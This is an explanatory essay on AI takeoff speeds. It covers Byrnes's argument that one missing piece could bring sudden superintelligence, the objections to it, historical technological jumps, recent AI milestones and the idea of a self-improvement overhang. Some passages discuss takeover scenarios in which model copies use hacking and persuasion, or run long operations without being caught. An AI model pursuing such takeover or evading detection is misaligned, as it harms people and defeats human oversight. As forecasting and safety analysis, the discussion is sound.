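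An AI with this core would learn skills as people do. Someone operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot tries the controls and gets much better within hours. Byrnes expects future AI to learn the same way, so neither people nor other AIs would have to develop a separate system for each kind of work.

Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI, and could also train one from scratch using less than a thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. Training on one card might take many months or longer, but Byrnes thinks researchers would use something like ten data-centre chips. A thousandth of GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ operations is 2 × 10²². Ten Nvidia H100s can together perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second, so at full efficiency they would need 23 days. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to use ten chips for that long.

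The most alarming number in the essay is Byrnes's estimate that once the new method produces an AI clearly relevant to AGI, superintelligence is 0 to 30 person-years of research away. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years.

The difference comes from imitation. A language model acquires many human abilities early because it learns to continue human text, but Byrnes thinks imitation stops adding ability near the limit of human knowledge. An AI that learned like a brain would lack this head start and would have to work its way up to human understanding. Until then, it would look worse than a language model and attract little attention. Byrnes thinks anything that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would already have stopped it from reaching human understanding.

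Byrnes compares progress beyond human-level AI to the development of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that mastered chess as well as Go. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes little more. A human-level AI would also have obvious ways to improve, such as adding artificial neurons, thinking faster and running many copies that share what they learn. He says anyone who expects slow progress at this stage should name the obstacle that would cause it.

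### Objections to Byrnes

In the comments, several readers took up Byrnes's challenge to name an obstacle. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a simple idea isn't necessarily quick to develop. He thinks a guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers still took years to build models as good as today's. He expects early versions of any new method to need perhaps 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and thinks closing that gap would be slow.

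Greenblatt also examined the comparison with game-playing programs, and estimates that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman Go player takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Earlier Go programs had also taken many years to climb through the human range. One version of AlphaGo Zero rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, which seems to support Byrnes, but the final version used a larger network and much more training. Greenblatt's estimate allows for this difference.

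Whether a 300-fold increase in computing would slow anyone down depends on how much the new method needs at first. If ten chips can train the first human-level system, 3,000 can train the superhuman one, and large AI companies already own far more than that. But if Greenblatt is right about the early versions, the requirement could be much larger. One commenter puts the computing in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, so a system 1,000 times less efficient would need 3 × 10²⁶. Multiplying by 300 gives 9 × 10²⁸, or 180 times the 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the training run used above to estimate the number of copies. Companies would first have to spend years building more computing capacity or find better methods. Byrnes's prediction of a sudden leap therefore depends heavily on his low hardware estimate, which he does not defend in the essay and says is based largely on his own opinions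 about how the brain computes.

Another commenter questions whether the brain's algorithm is simple. Evolution works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful, so the brain may combine 20 separate innovations. Researchers might find a few of them, build a weak or very expensive AGI, and then need years to find the rest. The genome could hold a design that complicated. It has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, or roughly 750 megabytes. Most of that has nothing to do with learning, but a basic language model and its training procedure take only a few hundred lines of code, so the brain's design could be a thousand times more complicated and still fit easily.

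A third reader replied that researchers need not find the parts in the order in which evolution added them. Inventors developed the steam engine through many cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes himself gives a similar answer, that a brain-like AI would become impressive only when nearly finished.

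Some readers think that deep learning has already found the important part. Researchers have designed several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM. One commenter points out that these match the transformer but do not substantially exceed it, which suggests that most gains come from scale and that researchers are not close to finding a much better design. The commenter also cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". But developers train all these networks in much the same way, by predicting text, so the limit they share could come from the training. The comparison is good evidence that swapping one such network for another changes little, but weaker evidence about an AI that learns in a different way.

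Finally, the missing part might be an addition to language models. A commenter who has worked on models of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, thinks the cortex builds a model of the world by prediction, roughly as a transformer does. On this view, language models lack an equivalent of the regions beneath the cortex, and AGI will be a language model with extra parts. Byrnes replies that AI researchers already know about those other mechanisms and use them where they help. If the commenter is right, the companies with the best language models would probably benefit first, and the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario becomes much less likely.

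### Candidates for the missing piece

Current models seem to lack something. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that they have spread slowly outside programming because they lack the abilities most work requires. He disputes the common explanation that any new technology takes time to spread, borrowing Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once and a true AGI should be able to do the same. Legal liability and security concerns may also make employers hesitate, but they do not explain why models fail at long tasks inside the companies that build them.

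The candidate people name most often is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after deployment. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can use information in its context, the text it is currently processing, but an assistant that has made the same mistake for a month may make it again tomorrow. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy named the lack of continual learning among the main defects of AI agents and estimated that AGI was about a decade away.

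In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that imitation does not supply the ability to learn continually. A person who studies a new field for five years ends up with a changed brain. To imitate that person at the end, a network with fixed parameters would have to reproduce the effect of those changes just by reading a record of what the person had seen. Byrnes says in a comment on the post that the result would be far outside what the network can represent, however long the record. He accepts that developers could instead write a program that collects a model's experiences and keeps training it on them, and that this might work, but the learning would then come from the program and not from imitation. In the post, he also warns readers not to conclude from this argument alone that language models cannot reach superintelligence.

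Continual learning is the best candidate for a single missing piece. If a million copies of a model worked in a million offices and shared what they learned, each could soon know things that no human employee has time to learn. But the obvious method, training the network on new material, tends to damage what it learned before. Developers also have to stop a model from learning false or harmful lessons from its users. Early versions will probably learn slowly and badly, so even this breakthrough might take years to have its full effect.

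Long-term memory is related to continual learning but isn't the same thing. A person with amnesia who keeps a diary can look up what happened last year without having become any better at their job. AI products already keep notes and search them, which helps in a similar way. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and he has named memory, planning and continual learning among the weaknesses of current systems.

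Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the deeper problem is generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. In a November 2025 interview he said that models generalise far worse than people do. A teenager learns to drive in perhaps a few dozen hours, while a model may solve very hard programming problems and then fail at an easy one that looks slightly unfamiliar. If he is right, giving a model a permanent memory would help less than hoped, because the model would draw narrow lessons from what it remembered.

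Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes changing what the network predicts. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A language model predicts the next word, and a comparable video model predicts every pixel in the next frame. LeCun's system would first compress its input into a more abstract form and then predict in that form. Given video of a falling leaf, it could predict that the leaf will reach the ground without predicting every flutter on the way. He hopes such systems will learn more effectively than even the largest language model.

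Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to where language models get their data. His 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that search and learning work best in the long run because they are general methods that can use ever more computing power. Many people read it as a defence of language models. But according to the blog youngju.dev (2026), Sutton thinks these models have scaled up learning while relying on a finite stock of human text, and are still weak at acting in the world to create new data. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, wants to combine it with symbolic methods, which handle explicit rules and facts and which he has long favoured.

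Research judgement, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing, is a different sort of candidate for the missing piece. Models are poor at it, and nobody has proposed a single mechanism that would supply it. Human scientists acquire it over years of seeing their own projects succeed and fail, so a model that cannot learn from its own experience may lack judgement for the same reason that it repeats its mistakes. Alternatively, models may have to acquire judgement by training on thousands of research projects, each of which takes months to yield a result.

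These people agree more about what current AI lacks than about how to fix it. Memory, continual learning and generalisation could all depend on one better way of learning, in which case a single discovery would supply all three, or each could need its own solution. Nobody can tell yet, because nobody has a method that completely fixes even one of them.

### Nothing missing, or many things

Cannell thinks nothing essential is missing. He argues that intelligence comes from a general learning method, that evolution and AI researchers have both produced versions of it, and that the main remaining requirement is training compute. He estimates that a human brain uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in its first 30 years. In 2023 he predicted that AGI would need about as much training as GPT-4, and that superintelligence would need far more. Developers have since trained larger models that are still not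 AGI by most definitions. This is some evidence against his AGI prediction, although he allowed that human brains are better than GPT-4 at solving unfamiliar problems and that other ways of scaling up might be needed.

Others reach a similar conclusion from how developers train models. Developers now follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, and they can create practice tasks for more and more kinds of work. On this view, a model that is bad at long projects needs more practice at them. Greenblatt is less certain. In 2025 he estimated that, if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65 per cent chance that language models and related training will be the main route to it or to AI that fully automates AI research. He very tentatively gave only about a 30 per cent chance that anyone will reach superintelligence mainly by scaling them up.

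Support for these views varies between groups. Byrnes guesses that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as being on a continuous path to superintelligence. But in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is old by the standards of this field, and someone who doubts that scaling is enough may still expect scaling with ordinary refinements to produce AGI.

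At the other extreme, AI may lack many things. Karpathy's 2025 list also included weaknesses in using computers and in handling images and sound. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly consider the possibility that humans crossed their threshold only once many different abilities had each become good enough.

How much one breakthrough would help depends on how many abilities are still weak. Suppose a long project needs five abilities and succeeds only if all five work, independently of one another. If four of them work 95 per cent of the time and memory works 10 per cent of the time, the project succeeds 0.95⁴ × 0.1, or about 8 per cent, of the time. Raising memory to 95 per cent raises the success rate to 77 per cent, which would look like a sudden breakthrough. Now suppose judgement also starts at 10 per cent. The project then succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. Fixing memory raises that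 only to 8 per cent, and fixing judgement as well raises it to 77 per cent.

So a long list of missing pieces doesn't guarantee gradual progress at the end. Developers could solve most of the problems over ten years with modest results, and then the last solution could have a dramatic effect. But different tasks need different mixtures of abilities, and people can cover for an AI's weak points. Each fix would therefore make AI useful for some new kinds of work, and the economy would see a series of smaller jumps.

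*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AGI may not be far off even if it needs a new paradigm. Some people find that need comforting because it seems to put AGI far in the future. Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for cases where we know only how long something has lasted. If *t* years have passed since the last advance of a certain size, the chance of waiting more than another *x* years is *t* ÷ (*t* + *x*). The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so the chance of waiting more than another nine years is 50 per cent, and the chance of an equally big advance within three years is 3 ÷ 12, or 25 per cent. Counting from the start of modern deep learning, 16 years before he wrote, gives a 25 per cent chance within about five years.

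This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that a new paradigm must be decades away, but it is a poor estimate of when AGI will arrive, because the next great advance might not supply what AGI needs, or AGI might need three such advances. Alexander also disagrees with Byrnes about what would follow. He expects companies to adopt a new paradigm only when language models stop improving, and he expects progress to continue from there at about the same rate as before. If he is right, someone could soon find a missing piece without causing a sudden leap in AI capability.

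### Language models in 2026

Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that language models would never scale to superintelligence, whatever extra data, training or supporting software developers gave them. He added that we would probably find out quite soon. At the time, a reader who works with mathematics reported that when asked to prove anything difficult, o3, then one of OpenAI's best reasoning models, produced a false proof more than 95 per cent of the time.

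Byrnes's essay used the Riemann Hypothesis as an example of a problem that can stay unsolved for a very long time despite a million-dollar prize. Mowshowitz now credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with proving it. If that is correct, a language model has helped to establish something that no human knew. That is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's suggestion that existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for such models, at least in a field where a computer can check the answers.

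Byrnes still thinks LLMs' abilities come mostly from imitation. In a more recent post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he argues that a model can learn something from every token of human text, while reinforcement learning needs vastly more tokens to teach it anything new. For example, a model that writes 10,000 tokens and then learns only whether its answer was right receives at most one bit of information. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, it receives about 0.08 bits per attempt on average. Reading 10,000 tokens of human text could give it thousands of bits.

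A small amount of information can be very valuable if it helps a model choose which of its existing skills to use. Mathematicians often prove new theorems by combining known techniques in a way nobody has tried. A model that learned the techniques from books, and learned through practice when to apply them, could go beyond human knowledge without inventing a new kind of reasoning. The same might be true of much scientific research.

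In June 2026 Byrnes clarified his view of language models' limits, saying he regretted having used the word "plateau". He compared the models to chess programs, which still improve every year but will never take over the world. He thinks language models may likewise keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. Success in mathematics does not refute this narrower claim. His test in 2025 was whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help.

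Longer tasks are better evidence, and so far they count against his view. In 2026 OpenAI's agents got much better at research tasks that take several hours, and newer models came close to METR's standard for designing AI tests. If an essential piece were missing, one would expect progress on such work to stall at some point, and it has not yet. However, an inability to learn from experience would be a much bigger problem over the years it takes to build a company than over tasks that last hours.

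Byrnes accepts that language models might be able to take over the world without becoming a proper superintelligence, though he would bet against it. This possibility is a gap in the missing-piece argument, because millions of copies of a model that is weak at inventing new ideas could still be very good at hacking, persuasion and running factories.

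## How often does one idea bring a sudden jump?

Step 3 of the argument is that someone could find the missing piece at any time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the extreme case, in which a single key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, with nothing in between. We can check how often discoveries in other fields brought jumps like this and how long people waited for them, though we can't know when a future discovery will come.

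### Jumps in the history of technology

The best-known count comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* by AI Impacts, a small research group that collected technologies that might have improved suddenly. For each one, the group fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to past records and extended it. When a new record beat this trend, they calculated how many years early it was. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. A jump is "robust" if it clearly departs from the earlier trend, which rules out trends so patchy that almost any new point would look surprising.

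Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material did this had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 physicists found a material that did it at over 90 kelvin. AI Impacts (2015) measures this as a jump of 140 years of progress, which is about 57 kelvin at the earlier rate.

The group examined 38 trends and found 14 large, robust jumps in 12 of the trends (32 per cent). Ten events caused all 14 jumps, because some events caused more than one. But the group had picked trends that it thought might contain jumps, so 32 per cent is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Another count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that only a third of those would pass a stricter test, which would reduce the share to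 8 per cent.

Nuclear weapons are the leading example of a sudden jump. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, that figure rose from 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500. If the old trend was exponential, the figure doubled every 500 years, and going from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 11 more doublings, or roughly 5,600 years. AI Impacts' fuller data give about 7,000 years. If the old trend was a straight line, the same jump would have taken three million years.

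A jump can also almost disappear when it is measured against a different curve. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following a hyperbola, a curve that climbs more and more steeply towards a fixed date. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

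Only a few of the ten events came from a new idea. Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor did, and the George Washington Bridge relied partly on a new theory of bridge design. Brunel seems to have built the Great Eastern because he liked the idea of a giant ship, and it lost money for years. Germany built the Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles into the air, mainly to frighten Parisians, and might have been able to build one earlier if it had wanted to. Even nuclear weapons took much more than the idea of a chain reaction. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

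Steady improvement in a technology can produce a sudden jump. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when a modified bomber made the crossing in about 16 hours, at four times the speed of the best liner. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but that didn't affect the transatlantic record until they could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace points out that anyone watching the steady progress of rockets could have predicted it.

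Progress also tends to speed up after a jump. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After 1987, for example, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. This pattern fits the idea that a breakthrough makes further gains easier, though Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking. The pyramids are a counterexample. The Egyptians raised the record for the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

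AI Impacts studied two trends in AI: the rating of the best chess program, and the error rate in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Neither trend contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the ImageNet error rate from about 26 per cent to about 16, a result that did much to start the modern boom in deep learning. The error rate had been falling by about 2.4 percentage points a year, so AlexNet made roughly four years of progress in one.

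AI now improves so quickly that a jump of four years' progress would be enormous. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes half the time. By several estimates, it has recently doubled about every four months. Four years at that rate is 12 doublings, or a factor of about 4,000, which would take AI from tasks of one working day to tasks of 16 working years. AI Impacts would not class even that as a moderate jump. Its finding that large jumps are rare is therefore weak evidence about how often jumps big enough to matter in AI occur.

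It is also unclear how to turn the study into a probability. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which gives about a 1 per cent chance in a decade. But 1.4 per cent of new records were jumps of this kind, so a trend that sets 20 records has about a 25 per cent chance of at least one. AI developers set records far more often than shipbuilders did. If the chance of a jump depends on effort rather than elapsed time, the second calculation is the better guide.

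### Does a worse version come first?

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gives a reason to expect few sudden jumps in AI. It is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If the worse version is nearly as valuable, competitors will build it first. So a slightly worse AGI should come before AGI, and that weaker system would already transform the world.

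Progress of this kind could still be very fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that he was wrong and takeoff would be fast.

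In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, many years after they could have been invented, but he lists some exceptions. People carried suitcases for decades before anyone put wheels on them. The "torpedo bat", a baseball bat that is thickest where the player usually hits the ball, caught on only in 2025. He adds Bitcoin and, with some hesitation, nuclear chain reactions. In science, he mentions the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose simple framework for reasoning about cause and effect ended decades of confusion.

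Suitcase wheels show that people can overlook a simple and valuable idea, but no one was spending billions of dollars to find that one. Bitcoin had weaker predecessors, cryptographers had already published most of its parts, and it was worth almost nothing for its first year. Both cases are very different from advanced AI, which thousands of well-funded researchers are trying to build.

The chain reaction is a much better example, because a lump of uranium slightly too small to sustain one is useless as a bomb. An aircraft that could fly only 1,500 miles was likewise useless for crossing the Atlantic. Christiano's argument works where customers will pay for something that is 90 per cent as good, as they have with every generation of language model. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to remain unimpressive until it is nearly finished. If so, competition would not produce a useful early version,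 just as there is no useful early version of the uranium bomb.

### The Riemann Hypothesis as a test

Byrnes's other example is the Riemann Hypothesis, which was posed in 1859 and was still unsolved when he wrote in June 2025. He thought it might still have an elegant proof, and that the core of intelligence might likewise be simple but hard to find.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Press reports since then have disagreed about whether the problem is solved. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* described the proof that day as unverified, which was right at the time. *Verification files for the Lean proof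 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that by that evening all 175,187 files had compiled and two independently written checking programs had accepted the full proof. Other checks were still running.

A proof in Lean can mislead people if the code proves a statement other than the famous one, or if the checking program has a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (21 November 2026) covers both possibilities. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the statement experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the proof could now be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs.

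So the hypothesis is proved, although mathematicians do not yet understand the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement historic and expects understanding the proof to be arduous (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). On 4 December, Forshaw still referred to Alpöge's "claim" and reported that the institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize (*What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, 2026). That indecision casts no doubt on the proof, because the institute's rules, which it wrote before AI could do this kind of work, require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

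The result gives some support to both Christiano and Byrnes. A weaker version did come first. Under the Riemann Hypothesis, certain zeros of a function all have a real part of exactly ½, while the quasi-Riemann Hypothesis requires only that their real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that OpenAI announced a proof of the weaker statement on 6 October. But the full proof followed only about six weeks later, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating still called it a "very big leap forward". Thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that, a week before the full proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

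So far, the proof also does not look like one simple idea. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that early reviewers see a core idea in it, which is to apply methods from a related set of problems, the Weil conjectures, to the whole numbers. But the proof also draws on a wide range of other results. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it greatly. If they do, Byrnes will have been right that a hard problem can have a fairly simple answer, though the first people to reach it may take a very complicated route.

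### Three jumps in AI

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary. A transformer uses an operation called attention, which lets the network relate each word directly to the others. It can process a whole passage at once during training, which suits modern chips. Attention was already a few years old, and the new idea was to build the network around it and drop the word-by-word processing.

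The transformer changed the course of AI, but people who used AI in 2017 would hardly have noticed. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, it scored 28.4, about two points more than the best earlier system. Its larger effects came as developers scaled it up. Astral Codex Ten says that this took up most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. A 2020 study cited in *Foom & Doom 1* shows why scaling worked, since transformers and the older networks improve along different curves as they grow.

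Reasoning models caused a much faster change. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released an early version of its first one, o1, in September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method. It took a model trained only to predict text, gave it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it for correct answers in the required format, without giving it human examples of good reasoning. During this training, the score of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 per cent to 71.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students.

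For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. The training software rates each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer is then rated about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, every rating is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

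The method needs a model that already succeeds now and then, which developers had built through years of ordinary progress. When DeepSeek applied the method to a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, the AIME score reached only 47 per cent. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and researchers had been asking models to reason step by step since at least 2022. The jump came when developers combined these ideas with a strong enough model. Someone who had tried this five years earlier would probably have concluded that it did not work.

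ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows an even steeper rise. It puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the AI has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

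Nobody has identified a single idea behind this rise. The three scores come from models by two companies, and each model differed from earlier ones in many ways. Developers also had six months to practise for a test whose format they knew. The software around the model mattered a lot too. The 62.7 per cent comes from the foundation's standard harness, the program that shows the model each situation and carries out its moves. The same model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. This suggests that handling memory was one of the main remaining obstacles, and that fairly ordinary engineering could largely remove it, at least in these games.

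### How smooth averages hide sudden gains

Broad measures of AI have risen much more evenly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Reasoning models arrived during the faster period and may have caused part of the change, but they didn't produce an obvious jump in the best score.

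METR's time horizons look similar. METR put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released 29 months later, at 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase that amounts to a doubling about every five months. METR has since lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which barely changes this rate. Many models came out in between, and none was years ahead of the trend.

An index can rise smoothly even when scores on the individual tests in it jump. Suppose an AI's chance of passing a test is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*/2)), where *x* is its ability minus the test's difficulty, both in index points. The AI passes less than 1 per cent of the time when it is ten points short, 8 per cent when it is five points short, and 92 per cent when it is five points over. If its ability rises by 15 points a year, its chance of passing goes from 8 to 92 per cent in eight months. An index that combines a hundred tests of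 different difficulty would show no jump, because a few of the scores would be rising sharply at any given time.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this pattern quite well. The natural way to measure progress on such a curve is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score. It rose from −5.3 in March to −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September, or about one unit a month in both periods. Three results are too few to establish a trend, but they are compatible with steady improvement that happened to pass through the difficult part of one test.

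Practical usefulness can change even more suddenly than test scores. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An AI that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes the job 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step it finishes 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. A manager would have no use for the first system but could reasonably give the job to the third.

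AI Impacts' data show a similar contrast in older technologies. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six trends in a product's overall performance. An AI takeover would depend on particular abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computers or running a long operation without being caught, and any of these could improve suddenly while average ability rose at its usual pace.

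### How long until the next paradigm?

Scott Alexander applied Lindy's Law to AI in a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. Under the law, if the last advance was *t* years ago, the chance of waiting more than another *s* years for the next one is *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). This follows from assuming that we are living at a random moment in the gap between two advances. If the gap lasts *T* years, the fraction that has already passed, *t* ÷ *T*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. We will wait more than another *s* years only if *T* is greater than *t* + *s*, which means that *t* ÷ *T* is less than *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*), and the chance of that is *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

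Alexander calculated a 25 per cent chance of another advance as big as the transformer, then nine years old, within three years. The result is nearly the same if such advances arrive at a constant average rate of one every nine years. The chance of at least one within *s* years is then 1 − e^(−*s*/9), or about 28 per cent for three years.

| Further years | Chance of an advance by Lindy's Law | Chance at a constant rate |
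|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 3 | 25% | 28% |
| 9 | 50% | 63% |
| 27 | 75% | 95% |

The two methods' estimates differ mainly over decades, because under Lindy's Law advances of this size could be much rarer than one every nine years. Over three years, the estimate depends far more on which advance is chosen than on which method is used. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early type of neural network, and the use of human feedback to turn language models into chatbots, and his formula gives very different results for each.

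| Most recent advance of this size | Years before 2026 | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 60% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 5% |

An advance as big as the transformer might not be enough for AGI. If it has a 30 per cent chance of being enough, the 25 per cent chance of such an advance becomes a 7.5 per cent chance of AGI. Two such advances could also arrive within three years. If they arrive at a constant average rate of one every nine years, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being enough, a sufficient advance arrives on average once every 30 years. The chance of at least one within three years is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent.

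Small advances are more frequent than large ones but less likely to be enough. Suppose another advance like step-by-step reasoning has a 5 per cent chance of producing AGI, and one like deep learning has a 50 per cent chance. Multiplying these by the table's chances that each kind of advance occurs gives 3 per cent and 8 per cent. People who call both kinds "breakthroughs" can easily combine the frequency of the small advances with the large ones' chance of producing AGI, which gives 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent, and is far too high.

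Alexander thinks Lindy's Law probably overestimates the wait. He argues that growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for easy discoveries running out, and he expects AI to speed up the search. The gaps in his list shrink from 43 years to 7, then 5, then 2, which seems to support him, but this may partly be because we remember recent advances in more detail. A historian in 2060 might include the transformer and leave out the chatbots.

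Important advances are also hard to recognise when they happen. In 2018 the transformer was mainly a better way to translate sentences, and few people would have seen it as the start of a new paradigm. Researchers may already have published the next paradigm as a modest result on some small problem. If so, the only remaining delay is the time it takes someone to notice it and scale it up. That took about five years for the transformer, and Alexander expects it to take much less next time because the large AI companies already own the chips.

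## What is a self-improvement overhang?

A "self-improvement overhang" is the set of improvements an AI could quickly make to itself, or to its successor, once it is able to look for them. The phrase is informal, and people who use it do not always mean quite the same thing. One more breakthrough would not by itself produce an AI that could overwhelm humanity. Large further gains would also have to follow quickly, and people who argue that they would do so think many of those gains are already waiting to be found.

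### Why improvements go unmade

Some improvements go unmade because nobody is skilled enough to find them. Others need specialists who are busy with other work, and many would cost more in specialists' wages than they would save. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on training models. A change that cuts this by 1 per cent saves $10 million, so someone will soon make it. One that cuts it by 0.001 per cent saves only $10,000 and may go unmade for years, though 10,000 such changes would together save nearly 10 per cent.

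An AI that reaches the necessary level of skill could make many of these changes in quick succession. For example, a training system might contain 200 routines that would run faster if an expert rewrote them. While an AI is slightly below the expert's level, the code it writes fails and the company throws it away. After a small improvement takes it slightly above that level, it could rewrite all 200 routines in a week, because the company can set 200 copies to work at once.

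Google has already made some gains of this kind. Its AlphaEvolve system uses a language model to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the training of the language models it runs on, though people still decided which of its algorithms to use.

### A stock or a loop?

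Suppose AI developers normally find two improvements a year, each of which makes AI 10 per cent more efficient. Efficiency then grows by 21 per cent a year. Suppose also that 20 more improvements of the same size are slightly too hard for the developers, but a new AI can make them all in a month. Together they multiply efficiency by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, which is ten years of progress at the old rate. After that month, none of those 20 improvements are left to make, and progress returns to two improvements a year.

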